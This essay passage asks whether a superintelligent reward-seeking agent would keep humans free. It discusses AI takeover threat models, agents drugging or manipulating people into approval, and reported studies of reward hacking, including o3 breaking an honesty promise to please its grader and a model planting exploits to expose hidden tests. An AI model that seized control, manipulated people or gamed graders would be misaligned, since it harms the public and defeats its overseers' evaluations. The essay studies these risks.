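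A superintelligence might be 99.9% sure of winning, and would then rebel even if it trusted the developers completely. Redwood Research accepts this and says that the method won't work indefinitely, because an AI vastly more powerful than humanity would still be at high risk of taking control. So Redwood and Cohen disagree less than they seem to. A small remaining chance of losing the reward is a good reason for the agent to start a war only if it can't lose that war.

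As long as the developers' rewards work, they leave people free, because the agent gains nothing by controlling people. But the agent would treat people who had never had an original thought the same way, because the only human decision that matters to it is whether developers keep rewarding it. Since free developers could decide to stop, a patient agent would prefer developers who are unable to change their minds.

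### An agent that wants approval

Cohen also considers a reward that comes from a person at a computer, who types in how satisfied they are. An agent that cared about the satisfaction itself, rather than the typed report, would have a reason for restraint because, as he points out, the person might not be satisfied if the AI took over the world to make sure they stayed satisfied.

Unlike the number-seeking agent, an agent that seeks approval also needs a mind that can approve. Stored records can't approve of anything new. If a simulated person can approve, the agent could replace people with software. If only living people count, it has a strong reason to keep some of them alive, but an argument for freedom still has to show that their approval would be worth less to the agent if they weren't free.

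The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gives the example of an AI that drugs people into approving of it. If the agent's goal is approval, whatever causes it, then drug-induced approval counts as much as any other, and drugging people is a very efficient way to get it. A drugged population would also be less likely to revolt, and the agent could choose people who were easy to please and breed more of them.

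The agent could also use subtler methods than drugs. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* notes that an agent could exploit people's biases, even by accident, and mentions an algorithm that earns reward when a user enters the correct password. The algorithm nominally asks for the password but has an incentive to tell the user what it is. A superintelligence that persuaded people to want something and then supplied it would be doing much the same thing, and those people might be very pleased with the result.

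People who think for themselves are also hard to please all at once. Suppose a town splits 60 to 40 over where to build a bridge. Whichever site the agent chooses, at least 40% of the town will be disappointed. It could look for a third site, but if it can easily change people's minds, it would do better to persuade everyone to want the same one. Free thought helps people find mistakes partly because they disagree, but that disagreement also limits this agent's score.

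An agent that has to earn people's approval has reason to let them think for themselves, because it needs their honest opinions to learn what they like. It would lose this reason once it could change what they like, and a superintelligence is likely to reach that point. It could then replace free opinions with opinions it made itself, much as Thompson's AI might replace miners with machines.

The obvious solution is to make the agent want only approval that it hasn't manufactured. It would then gain nothing from drugs, manipulation or selective breeding, and it would have a reason to leave people's beliefs and aims alone. I think this is the only version of the approval-seeking agent that reliably protects free thought, but it does so because freedom is now part of its final goal. The argument from usefulness was meant to work even if the AI had no decent values, whereas this solution requires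 the AI's makers to give it a decent and rather subtle value.

They would also have to decide what counts as manufacturing approval. A good teacher changes what pupils want to read, and an AI that answered questions would constantly change people's opinions. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* offers a strict standard: an agent can't manipulate the process by which it learns its goal if it can't influence that process at all. One way to meet this standard would be to define the goal by what people wanted on some past date, which the agent couldn't change. But the agent could then work from records and wouldn't need anyone to go on thinking. Later generations would be free only if people on that date had wanted them to be.

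### An agent that wants something else

Both of those agents want something closely tied to reward. On Hear This Idea, the interviewer raised with Cohen an objection from Alex Turner, who led the work on power. Turner argues that trained agents don't end up trying to get reward. If an AI gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens the habits of recognising rubbish and finding the bin. The AI may never have thought about reward, so there may be no such thought for training to strengthen.

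The interviewer compared this to breeding dogs. If you breed from the dog in each litter that does best at a task, you eventually get dogs that are very good at it, and none of them has to know that anyone was choosing. Evolution selected people for having descendants in much the same way, yet few of us organise our lives around having as many as possible.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where training produced the wrong goal. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right through the level instead. Nobody had chosen that goal, and it had little to do with the coin or the reward.

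Cohen's main reply concerns agents that have to work out what to do in unfamiliar situations. An AI that plays one new video game after another can't succeed by habit alone. It has to look for evidence of what counts as winning, such as the score on the screen, and it could tamper with that evidence. He accepts that a chess program might simply want to win at chess. In his terms, such a program is so strongly inclined to believe that reward comes from winning that it never considers anything else. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person could without trying to. He thinks evolution is slow and can respond only to what has actually happened. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. But a training algorithm with a good model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations and correct it before those situations arose.

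Cohen is probably right that a very capable agent must pay attention to evidence about its goal, but the evidence need not become the goal. A doctor watches a patient's temperature closely, but wants the patient to recover and wouldn't cool the thermometer to get a lower reading. Turner's objection is strongest against the assumption that training necessarily makes reward the goal. It is less reassuring about language models, because they learn a great deal about reward from text before anyone trains them with it, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there.

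If Turner is right about a particular superintelligence, we can infer almost nothing about how it would treat people from the fact that reward shaped it. An agent that wants to run to the right has no use for human thought. The bridge designer that loves cables might value engineers until it had better ones. An agent that wants surprising theorems might value free mathematicians for much longer, if they could still prove theorems it couldn't. Steps 2 to 5 of the argument have to start again from whatever the agent wants, which its makers may not know.

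They may not be able to tell from its behaviour either. An agent that wants something else can still pursue a high score to avoid being retrained or to be given more influence. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, and point out that such an agent has no reason to keep satisfying its grader once the grader can no longer affect what it cares about.

### What trained models do

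Evidence from current models mainly concerns whether training produces agents that pursue their score. Højmark and colleagues cite a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training a model on open cheating makes it misbehave more on prompts unlike those in its training. They suggest that such a model comes to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task properly.

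Misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal what goal a model is pursuing, so Højmark and colleagues, who work at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tried changing what models believed about their graders. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and style guides. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. None of the documents described an AI acting on these preferences, because the model might otherwise have simply imitated that AI.

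The researchers had the grader and the leadership want opposite things so that a model couldn't please both. If a model learns only that graders like a certain style of code, it may adopt the style because it supposes that users like it too. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was trying to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during capability training that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

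| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so nearly all of the change came from teaching it that the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty seems to have depended heavily on what it thought would score well.

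Across 14 coding tests, o3 also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. When the researchers set other authorities against each other, such as users against the leadership, the results changed comparatively little. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat for reward. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

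These large effects make it hard to maintain that models trained with reward never learn to pursue it. But the tests mostly involved coding, and the researchers warn that a model might seek reward only on tasks that resemble its training. They also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority.

A model's written reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can mention its grader without acting on the thought, or act on it without saying so. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a user claims to be one of a model's graders. A second AI then reads the model's private reasoning and records separately whether the model mentions the claim there, treats it as a reason to answer, or suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues report two findings that Anthropic made by looking inside its models. A monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5%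 of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of graders in Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and received less reward.

Some models have cheated to raise their scores. Højmark and colleagues report that the testing organisation METR detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. During this pre-release evaluation, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

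None of this shows which of the three bridge designers we would get. The AI that wants tens would follow the grader's preferences, and so would the AI that loves cables if it thought a low score would lead someone to retrain it. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish between them. A model that breaks a promise to finish a coding task also hasn't shown that it would seize the machine that scores it and guard it against comets. Cohen's agent plans over millions of years, while these tests each last for one task. They make his starting point more plausible, since models do form beliefs about where their reward comes from and act on them, but they can't show how far a superintelligence would go.

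The o3 tests also provide some evidence against the hope that a reward-seeking agent would need human judgement. The model tried to satisfy an automated grading program, and it overruled its users and developers.

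## Whether human minds can add anything to a stronger mind

A superintelligence that doesn't care what people think of it might still find their judgments useful on other subjects, such as the path of a comet. It would presumably estimate the path much better than any person, but it would still make errors, and it could sometimes reduce them by giving a little weight to people's worse estimates. How much this helps depends on how much worse those estimates are and whether they tend to err in the same direction as its own.

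### The arithmetic of independent errors

In 1969 Bates and Granger combined pairs of forecasts using the weights that minimized the variance of the combined forecast's error, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the work that followed. For an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is not too high or too low on average, the variance is the average squared error, so an estimate with a typical error of 10 has a variance of 100.

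Suppose the agent's typical error is 1 and a human's is 10. The agent gives the human's estimate a weight of w and its own a weight of 1 − w. If their errors are independent, the combined variance is

(1 − w)² + 100w².

This is smallest when w is 1/101, where it equals 100/101, so the human reduces the agent's error variance by 1/101, or about 1%. Even a far less accurate human would reduce it slightly.

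Larger groups are easier to analyze using precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. When errors are independent and the estimates are optimally weighted, the precision of the combined estimate is the sum of the individual precisions. The agent has a precision of 1 and each human has a precision of 0.01, so a hundred humans with independent errors contribute as much precision as the agent does. Combining their estimates with the agent's halves its error variance.

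Real people's errors are rarely independent. As *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) points out, even people who decide separately tend to rely on similar information or to process it in similar ways. Suppose the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1, on a scale where 0 means no tendency to go wrong together and 1 means perfect agreement. The average of n people's estimates then has a variance of

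100 × (0.1 + 0.9/n).

Only the second part shrinks as more people join. For a hundred people the variance is 10.9, and they reduce the agent's error variance by 1/11.9, or about 8%. However many people join, the variance stays above 10, so the reduction stays below 1/11, or about 9%. All of humanity would then help the agent no more than ten independent people would. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits tend to be remarkably low.

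The table gives the share of the agent's error variance that people remove, as long as their errors are independent of the agent's.

| Typical human error | One person | 100 independent people | 100 people correlated at 0.1 | Any number correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the agent's | 50% | 99% | 90% | at most 91% |
| 10 times the agent's | 1% | 50% | 8% | at most 9% |
| 100 times the agent's | 0.01% | 1% | 0.09% | at most 0.1% |

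People may also share errors with the agent. If a single human's errors have a correlation of ρ with the agent's, the combined variance is

(1 − w)² + 100w² + 20ρw(1 − w).

When w is close to zero, the first term falls by about 2w and the last rises by about 20ρw, so giving the human some weight helps only if ρ is below 0.1. More generally, *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011) proves that mixing two unbiased forecasts helps only if the correlation is below the smaller typical error divided by the larger.

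The figure of 0.1 describes a person who merely repeats what the agent has said. Suppose the agent tells someone its estimate, and they pass it back with random slips of their own. Their error is the agent's error plus the slips, so if their typical error is still 10, its correlation with the agent's error is exactly 0.1. A million people like this would be no more useful, because averaging their answers would remove the slips and leave the agent with its own estimate.

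Above a correlation of 0.1, the best weight on people's opinion is negative, because people would be exaggerating the agent's mistakes. The agent could then improve its estimate by moving away from their opinion. At a correlation of 0.2, this reduces its error variance by about 1%, the same reduction it would get from one independent person. But the agent would have to know about the exaggeration, which is hard to discover if it doesn't know what its mistakes are.

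Weak judges therefore help a strong one mainly because they are independent of it. An agent that steers their thoughts can destroy that independence, and this is the best formal reason for it to leave people's thoughts alone. In the example, a hundred people would halve the agent's error variance if they were independent, but wouldn't reduce it at all if they repeated the agent's opinions.

How much information the agent loses depends on how it influences people, though. Suppose someone privately estimates 10, hears that the agent's estimate is 20, and answers 15. If the agent knows that people move halfway toward its estimate, it can work out that they started at 10, so it loses no information. It does lose information if people never form their own view, or if it can't tell how far they have moved.

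Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, note that people who see one another's predictions make more similar ones, and that the group's accuracy can suffer. But Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that social influence could help or harm, depending partly on how people's first estimates were distributed.

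A small reduction in variance may also be useless, since the agent might make the same decision without it. The reduction shrinks with the square of the gap in ability. If people's typical error were 1,000 times the agent's, one person's independent estimate would reduce the agent's error variance by one part in a million.

### Judges the agent could build

The agent could instead build independent judges of its own. They wouldn't have to be very independent, because they could be much more accurate than people. Suppose the agent builds one machine as accurate as itself, whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with its own. Averaging their two estimates reduces the error variance by 10%. In the example where people's typical error is 10 times the agent's and any two of them correlate at 0.1, no number of people could reduce it that much.

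But people would still add something. If the agent built a million such machines, each pair correlated at 0.8, the variance of their average would never fall below 0.8, because they would all share some of the same error. A hundred people whose errors were independent of that shared error could still reduce it by about 7%. A defender's best case is therefore a blind spot shared by everything the agent builds but not by people. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right that a superintelligence could design minds more varied than ours, but those minds would replace what people add only if some of them lacked that blind spot.

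Current language models often make the same mistakes, which makes them less promising as judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined pairs of models on questions that both got wrong. They gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of tests and 60% in another, at least about double the rate expected by chance. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. This may be partly because the questions that good models still miss have a very tempting wrong answer.

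Shared errors can make a panel of models less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions some model gave the correct answer but the vote did not select it.

An agent that relied on such a panel might also become too confident. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong together about once in 20 million questions. In a simulation where the hidden tendencies behind their answers had a correlation of 0.2, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and at 0.5 it happened about once in 66. Each time, the agent would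 see complete agreement and no sign of an error.

Different models also give similar responses when there is no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 responses to each request from every model, and scored how similar the responses were in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family produced the same motto when asked to write one for a page about success and wealth.

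These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how varied the responses should have been. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas in response to the same request still exceeded 0.8 similarity. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two or three times as often, so this baseline explains only some of the sameness. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and about 80% of the responses compared it to a river. But neither team asked a matched group of people, who might also make that comparison.

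Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made the responses more varied. A superintelligence could do much more, such as training its judges on different data or giving them different senses. But varied judges can still share a mistake. To test for one, the superintelligence would need questions whose answers it could check another way, and a blind spot might make it overlook those questions.

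### People and machines working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published from January 2020 to June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

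The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. Adding the AI improved on people's performance by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but adding people worsened the AI's performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. For example, an AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81%, and together they reached 90%.

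Most of these experiments predate the spread of chatbots, but the pattern has lasted. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone, but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better of the two by 0.35 standard deviations. That figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, and the researchers did only small checks of the agents' work. Results were better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task.

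A superintelligence shouldn't conclude from this that people have nothing to add. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. The people looking at hotel reviews would have scored 73% if they had accepted all of the AI's advice, but they did worse because they overruled it at the wrong times. A superintelligence would make the final decision itself and could ignore people's opinions when they weren't useful.

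Yudkowsky and Soares make the same kind of comparison on the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies. They say that a person and an AI together play chess worse than the AI alone, and that doctors who use AI often diagnose patients less accurately than the AI alone. The claim about doctors has good support. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

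The evidence from chess is less clear. In 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won a tournament in which grandmasters could use computers too, so people could once improve on a machine. Programs have become far stronger since, and most people who overrule one today probably make its play worse. But a player could always match the program by copying its moves. In both chess and medicine, comparing a person who uses a program with the program alone mainly measures whether people know when to defer, and doesn't measure how much the program could learn from them if it made the final decision.

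A better test uses a formula to set how much weight people's answers get. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, gave neuroscience experts and three language models pairs of research summaries, one genuine and one with altered results, and asked them to choose the genuine one. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts. A formula then combined everyone's answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

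Adding a human improved every team of models. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model, even though the human was less accurate, because the same questions tended to be difficult for the models. When the researchers made the formula ignore confidence, teams with a human no longer had a reliable advantage.

Earlier work on images supports the same explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, had people and image-recognition programs label 4,800 pictures, many with added noise. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two programs. If a superintelligence's errors had a correlation of 0.4 with ours, the rule above would give people positive weight only while their typical error was less than 2.5 times its own. Most people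 would fall outside that limit fairly early on the way to superintelligence.

Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models available because a vastly superior teammate may leave people with nothing to add. They observe that someone who is never wrong doesn't need a team. A superintelligence could sometimes be wrong and still have almost no need for one.

The gap between human and AI abilities can change quickly, as it has in forecasting. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting competitions, reported that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models and projected that the models would overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won one of the company's seasonal competitions for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). AIs also took second and fifth places, and humans took third and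 fourth.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches because they aren't strict head-to-head tests. The AIs may also be weaker on conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The experts consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought AIs were still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions.

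But people should be most useful when they are as accurate as the agent. In the table, one independent person of equal accuracy removes half the agent's error variance. A tournament ranks entries separately, so its results don't show whether the winner would have done better by giving some weight to the human in third place. Developers are already looking for independent judges among both people and machines. Hindustan Times reports that one company, Preseen, is trying to score news pundits on their past predictions to decide which ones its AI should use. Other developers have their AIs combine models from several companies and let them debate.

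### Facts, ideas and tastes

Besides possibly improving an estimate, people might tell the agent something it didn't know, think of something new, or simply have preferences that interest it.

Facts are the easiest human contribution to replace. A farmer may know which corner of a field floods, and a retired engineer may remember why a bridge has an odd bolt. An agent without this knowledge has a reason to ask them, but it can keep a copy of their answers. It could also learn much of this without them, for instance by putting a sensor in the field. Telling the Future describes a forecasting AI that read election results in Amharic from documents published by Ethiopia's electoral board, and says that in half an hour an AI can do research that would take the author a week.

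People keep producing new facts, such as who won yesterday's election, but most of these would be useless to an agent that had got rid of people.

People have a better chance of adding something by proposing new ideas, because a weak thinker doesn't have to be right very often. Suppose someone's suggestions are wrong 999 times out of 1,000. In an average, their opinion would deserve almost no weight. But if the suggestions are proofs that the agent can quickly check, it can discard the 999 failures and keep the success. Similarly, the 15 models that voted on Colombian law could have scored 98.4% instead of 84.3% if their answers had been easy to check.

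However, an agent that can check ideas quickly can also produce and check many of its own. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017, started with the rules of chess and no human games, and improved by playing against itself. It reached a superhuman level within 24 hours. It didn't need people to suggest moves because every game ended with a result it could learn from.

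Language models have begun to learn in a similar way. In 2025 a system called Absolute Zero improved at mathematics and programming by generating its own problems and running code to check its answers. It used no human examples of the problems, but it began with a model that had already learned from human writing, so its success doesn't show what a system could do without that writing.

Learning from one's own output is riskier when nothing checks that output. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained another on the first one's output, and repeated the process. The later models lost rare material and eventually wrote nonsense, a decline the researchers called model collapse. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

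A simple example shows why the rare material disappears. In it, someone draws 100 numbers from a bell curve, fits a new bell curve to them, draws 100 numbers from that one, and keeps going. With the standard fitting method, the variance falls by an average of 1% each round, because a finite sample tends to miss some of the extremes. Nothing in the process restores the lost variance, so after 100 rounds the average variance is 37% of what it was at the start.

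This doesn't prove that machines will always need fresh human thought. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models got worse much more slowly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that errors stopped growing when they added each round's synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. An agent could keep an archive of human writing without keeping any humans. To study comets, it would need fresh data from telescopes, and living people would be essential only if it wanted to keep up with what people were saying and thinking.

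It is harder to know whether AI can find new ideas in science without human help, as a dispute in September 2026 shows. Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, about 950 copies of Claude spent 21 hours searching a database for interesting examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. One copy found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual version of the enzyme. Anthropic estimated that an experienced scientist might need weeks or months for this kind of analysis.

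Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had studied the same system for four years without publishing. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the team regularly used Claude for three of those years and told it about key findings. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used this information to train later versions. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists couldn't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that the unpublished work played any part.

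If Anthropic is right, the AI took less than a day to repeat a finding that a human group had reached independently, and the group's independence was of little use to the AI. But the AI may have needed the humans to find the pattern, if Mestre's suspicion is right. Even on Anthropic's account, its scientists chose where to search, and earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme. Nobody yet knows what the system does. The case shows that AI can search very quickly through data that people have collected, but it doesn't show that AI could have managed without them.

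People may be harder to replace in choosing what to investigate than in searching for answers, because there is no quick way to check whether a question is worth ten years' work. But the agent could try far more questions than people can. Their suggestions would be worth its attention only if they led to ideas its own search rarely found, and it might be able to train a machine to search as people do.

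Tastes are different because they aren't estimates of something the agent could measure better. If someone prefers plum jam to apricot, that preference can't be a bad estimate of which jam they prefer. A superintelligence might predict the preference without asking, but the preference wouldn't exist without the person.

Current systems are poor at predicting tastes when people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 judgements of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each response. AI judges matched the human ratings less well when people disagreed, even if the responses were of similar quality overall. One would expect this from a system that has learned what people like on average. A superintelligence could presumably learn about individuals instead, and people already reveal a great deal about themselves through what they read and buy.

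Even if a superintelligence couldn't replace human judgment, it would need a reason to want it. An agent that wants people's approval has a reason to learn their tastes, but an agent that wants comet defences or paperclips has no use for their opinions of jam. People are hardest to replace in matters of taste, but fewer agents would want their judgment on those matters.

### A mind that didn't learn from us

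Nearly all of the evidence on language models comes from systems that learned from human writing, which could make people look less useful than they would be to a different kind of mind. A model that has read our textbooks has probably picked up some of our mistakes, and our opinions can't correct the mistakes we share. If its errors have a correlation of 0.4 with ours, we stop helping when our typical error is more than 2.5 times its own. If the errors of a mind that had learned only from telescopes and particle detectors had a correlation of 0.01 with ours, we could help until our typical error was 100 times its own.

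But today's models could make people look more useful than they would be to a superintelligence, because these models learned from human writing. Perhaps people can still correct them because they imitate us imperfectly, and a mind that learned from other sources wouldn't have that problem. The sameness that Jiang and colleagues found may come from training many models on much the same text. If a superintelligence trained its judges on different data, including some on no human writing at all, they might vary much more.

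Programs that learn games by playing themselves come closest to such a mind, and one of them had a weakness that people could exploit. In 2022 and 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, a program that had learned Go mainly by self-play and could beat the best human players. They found it misjudged large groups of stones arranged in a circle, and lost to opponents who surrounded those groups. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned this tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a similar program without computer help during play.

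This is a strong example for defenders of human thought, except that people hadn't found the weakness by themselves. Wang and colleagues had trained a second program to look for it, and human amateurs could beat that program at ordinary Go.

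## Whether useful thinking has to be free

If the agent can't replace human thinking and wants as much of it as it can get, that could be bad for the people who do the thinking. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that nobody has a more efficient way to make eggs than getting hens to lay them. Factory farms keep hens for that reason, and cage them because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster, and meat chickens with breasts so large that some of the birds can't walk. Even farmers who know their cattle well don't let them choose their own mates, because future profits depend on which animals breed.

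People who press farms to treat hens better do so because they care about hens. Wanting cheap eggs would never lead them to do it. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent with a use for people would treat them the way farms treat hens unless it also cared about them.

The weak point in the comparison is that a caged person may have worse ideas than a free one, whereas a caged hen still lays perfectly good eggs. If people do think worse in a cage, the agent has a reason to free them. Step 4 of the argument therefore depends on how much worse people think when they aren't free. Some of the best evidence comes from economists who have asked why masters, employers and dictators sometimes choose not to use force.

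### Where force works badly

Force works best on simple tasks that an overseer can watch. According to the National Humanities Center, plantations that used gang labour divided cultivation into simple tasks, which field hands did in step while a man with a whip watched. This made it easy to spot anyone who slowed down.

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that force suits work that needs effort much better than work that needs care. Fear and anger raise what psychologists call arousal, which helps people with physical tasks but not with mental ones. Cruel treatment also gives workers a motive to damage things.

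History fits this quite well. In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, the skilled men who cut the ore were all free, while unfree workers carried and ground it. Fenoaltea also estimates that a careless or angry slave in the American South could ruin about $200 of property, a quarter of an average slave's price. A Roman slave could tend a vineyard that had cost about five times his own price to plant, so his owner had much more reason to worry about his mood.

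Looking for mistakes in someone else's reasoning takes great care, so an agent that wanted people to do it would probably get poor results from threats. But slave owners who stopped using the whip didn't usually free anyone. They offered rewards, which could include a promise of freedom after years of good work, and someone working towards that promise is still a slave. John McDonogh, a Louisiana slave owner, let his skilled builders buy their freedom. He once refused $5,000 for a man who could buy his own freedom for $600, which Fenoaltea thinks looks more like philanthropy than business.

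### When the employer can't see effort

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) model an employer who can threaten a worker as well as pay her. He first decides how much to spend on "guns", their term for everything from armed guards to friendly courts. The worse he can make things for a worker who refuses the job, the less he has to pay one who accepts it. She then decides how hard to work. He sees only whether the job succeeds, so he pays her after a success and punishes her after a failure.

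In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion and effort rise together. A worker who tries hard succeeds often, so her employer has to pay her often, and a threat that lowers her wage saves him more. Employers also use less coercion on workers who have somewhere better to go. This may help explain why serfdom declined in Western Europe after the Black Death, when labour was scarce and serfs could run away to the towns. Under a single dominant agent, people would have nowhere else to go, so the model predicts more coercion. The model also shows that coercion always reduces the combined welfare of employer and worker, but the employer considers only his own.

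One of their results does favour freedom. A worker who becomes more useful to a coercive employer can expect him to coerce her more, so she has a reason not to learn skills that only he would value. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another explanation for Fenoaltea's pattern. Someone unusually good at finding the agent's mistakes might likewise have reason to hide it. However, Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that a coercive employer has more reason than an ordinary one to pay for training in such skills, and the agent could do the same.

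These results depend on the employer not being able to see how hard anyone is trying. If he could, he would dictate the best level of effort, and the amount of coercion would no longer depend on where else the worker could go. But the equations imply that he would use more coercion. Suppose that each unit of guns cuts the worker's wage by 1, and that each additional unit costs as much as the number of units he already has. If she succeeds 60% of the time and he pays her only when she succeeds, a unit saves him 0.6 on average, so he stops at 0.6 units. If he can dictate her effort, he saves the full 1 and buys 1 unit. A superintelligence that could watch people perfectly would therefore have more use for force.

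### Why a dictator might allow newspapers

In 2009 Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin asked why some dictators allow fairly free media when all of them would rather not. They argued that a dictator depends on officials, who may be lazy or corrupt and will try to hide it from him. Journalists can expose them, which lets him reward good officials and dismiss bad ones. But journalists also tell the public how badly the government is doing, which makes a revolt more likely. A dictator with plenty of oil can get rich even if his officials do their jobs badly, so he has little reason to take that risk. One without oil needs a working economy and may tolerate freer media. Comparing countries over time, the three economists found that media were less free where there was more oil, especially in non-democracies.

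A dictator without oil comes close to following the six steps. He doesn't value freedom for its own sake, but he can't get honest reports from newspapers he controls. His secret police could report to him instead, but they may have things to hide too.

A superintelligence would probably be more like the dictator with oil, because it could get its income from machines and sunlight. It might also have no human officials to worry about. If its subordinates were copies of itself, it could inspect them directly. It would have more use for outside witnesses if it depended on helpers it couldn't inspect, such as the specialists Gans's cautious AI is afraid to switch on.

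In all three accounts, the person in charge can't see something important: how much care a slave is taking, how hard a worker is trying, or what an official is doing. A superintelligence might be able to see all of these. In 2023 researchers at the University of Texas used brain scans to recover the gist of stories people were hearing or imagining, after training their method on about 16 hours of scans from each person. People could defeat the method by counting or telling themselves a different story, but they might not be able to defeat a superintelligence's version.

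An agent that could read minds could get a proof from a mathematician who kept it to herself, but not from one who was too frightened or bored to find it. So if control makes people think worse, even an agent that can see everything has a reason to leave them free, unless it can find a form of control that doesn't harm their thinking.

### Cheaper substitutes for free people

People's judgements can improve the agent's own because their errors are independent of its errors, but people don't have to be free for this to be true. A prisoner who has never heard the agent's opinion may judge more independently of it than a free citizen who asks for its advice every day.

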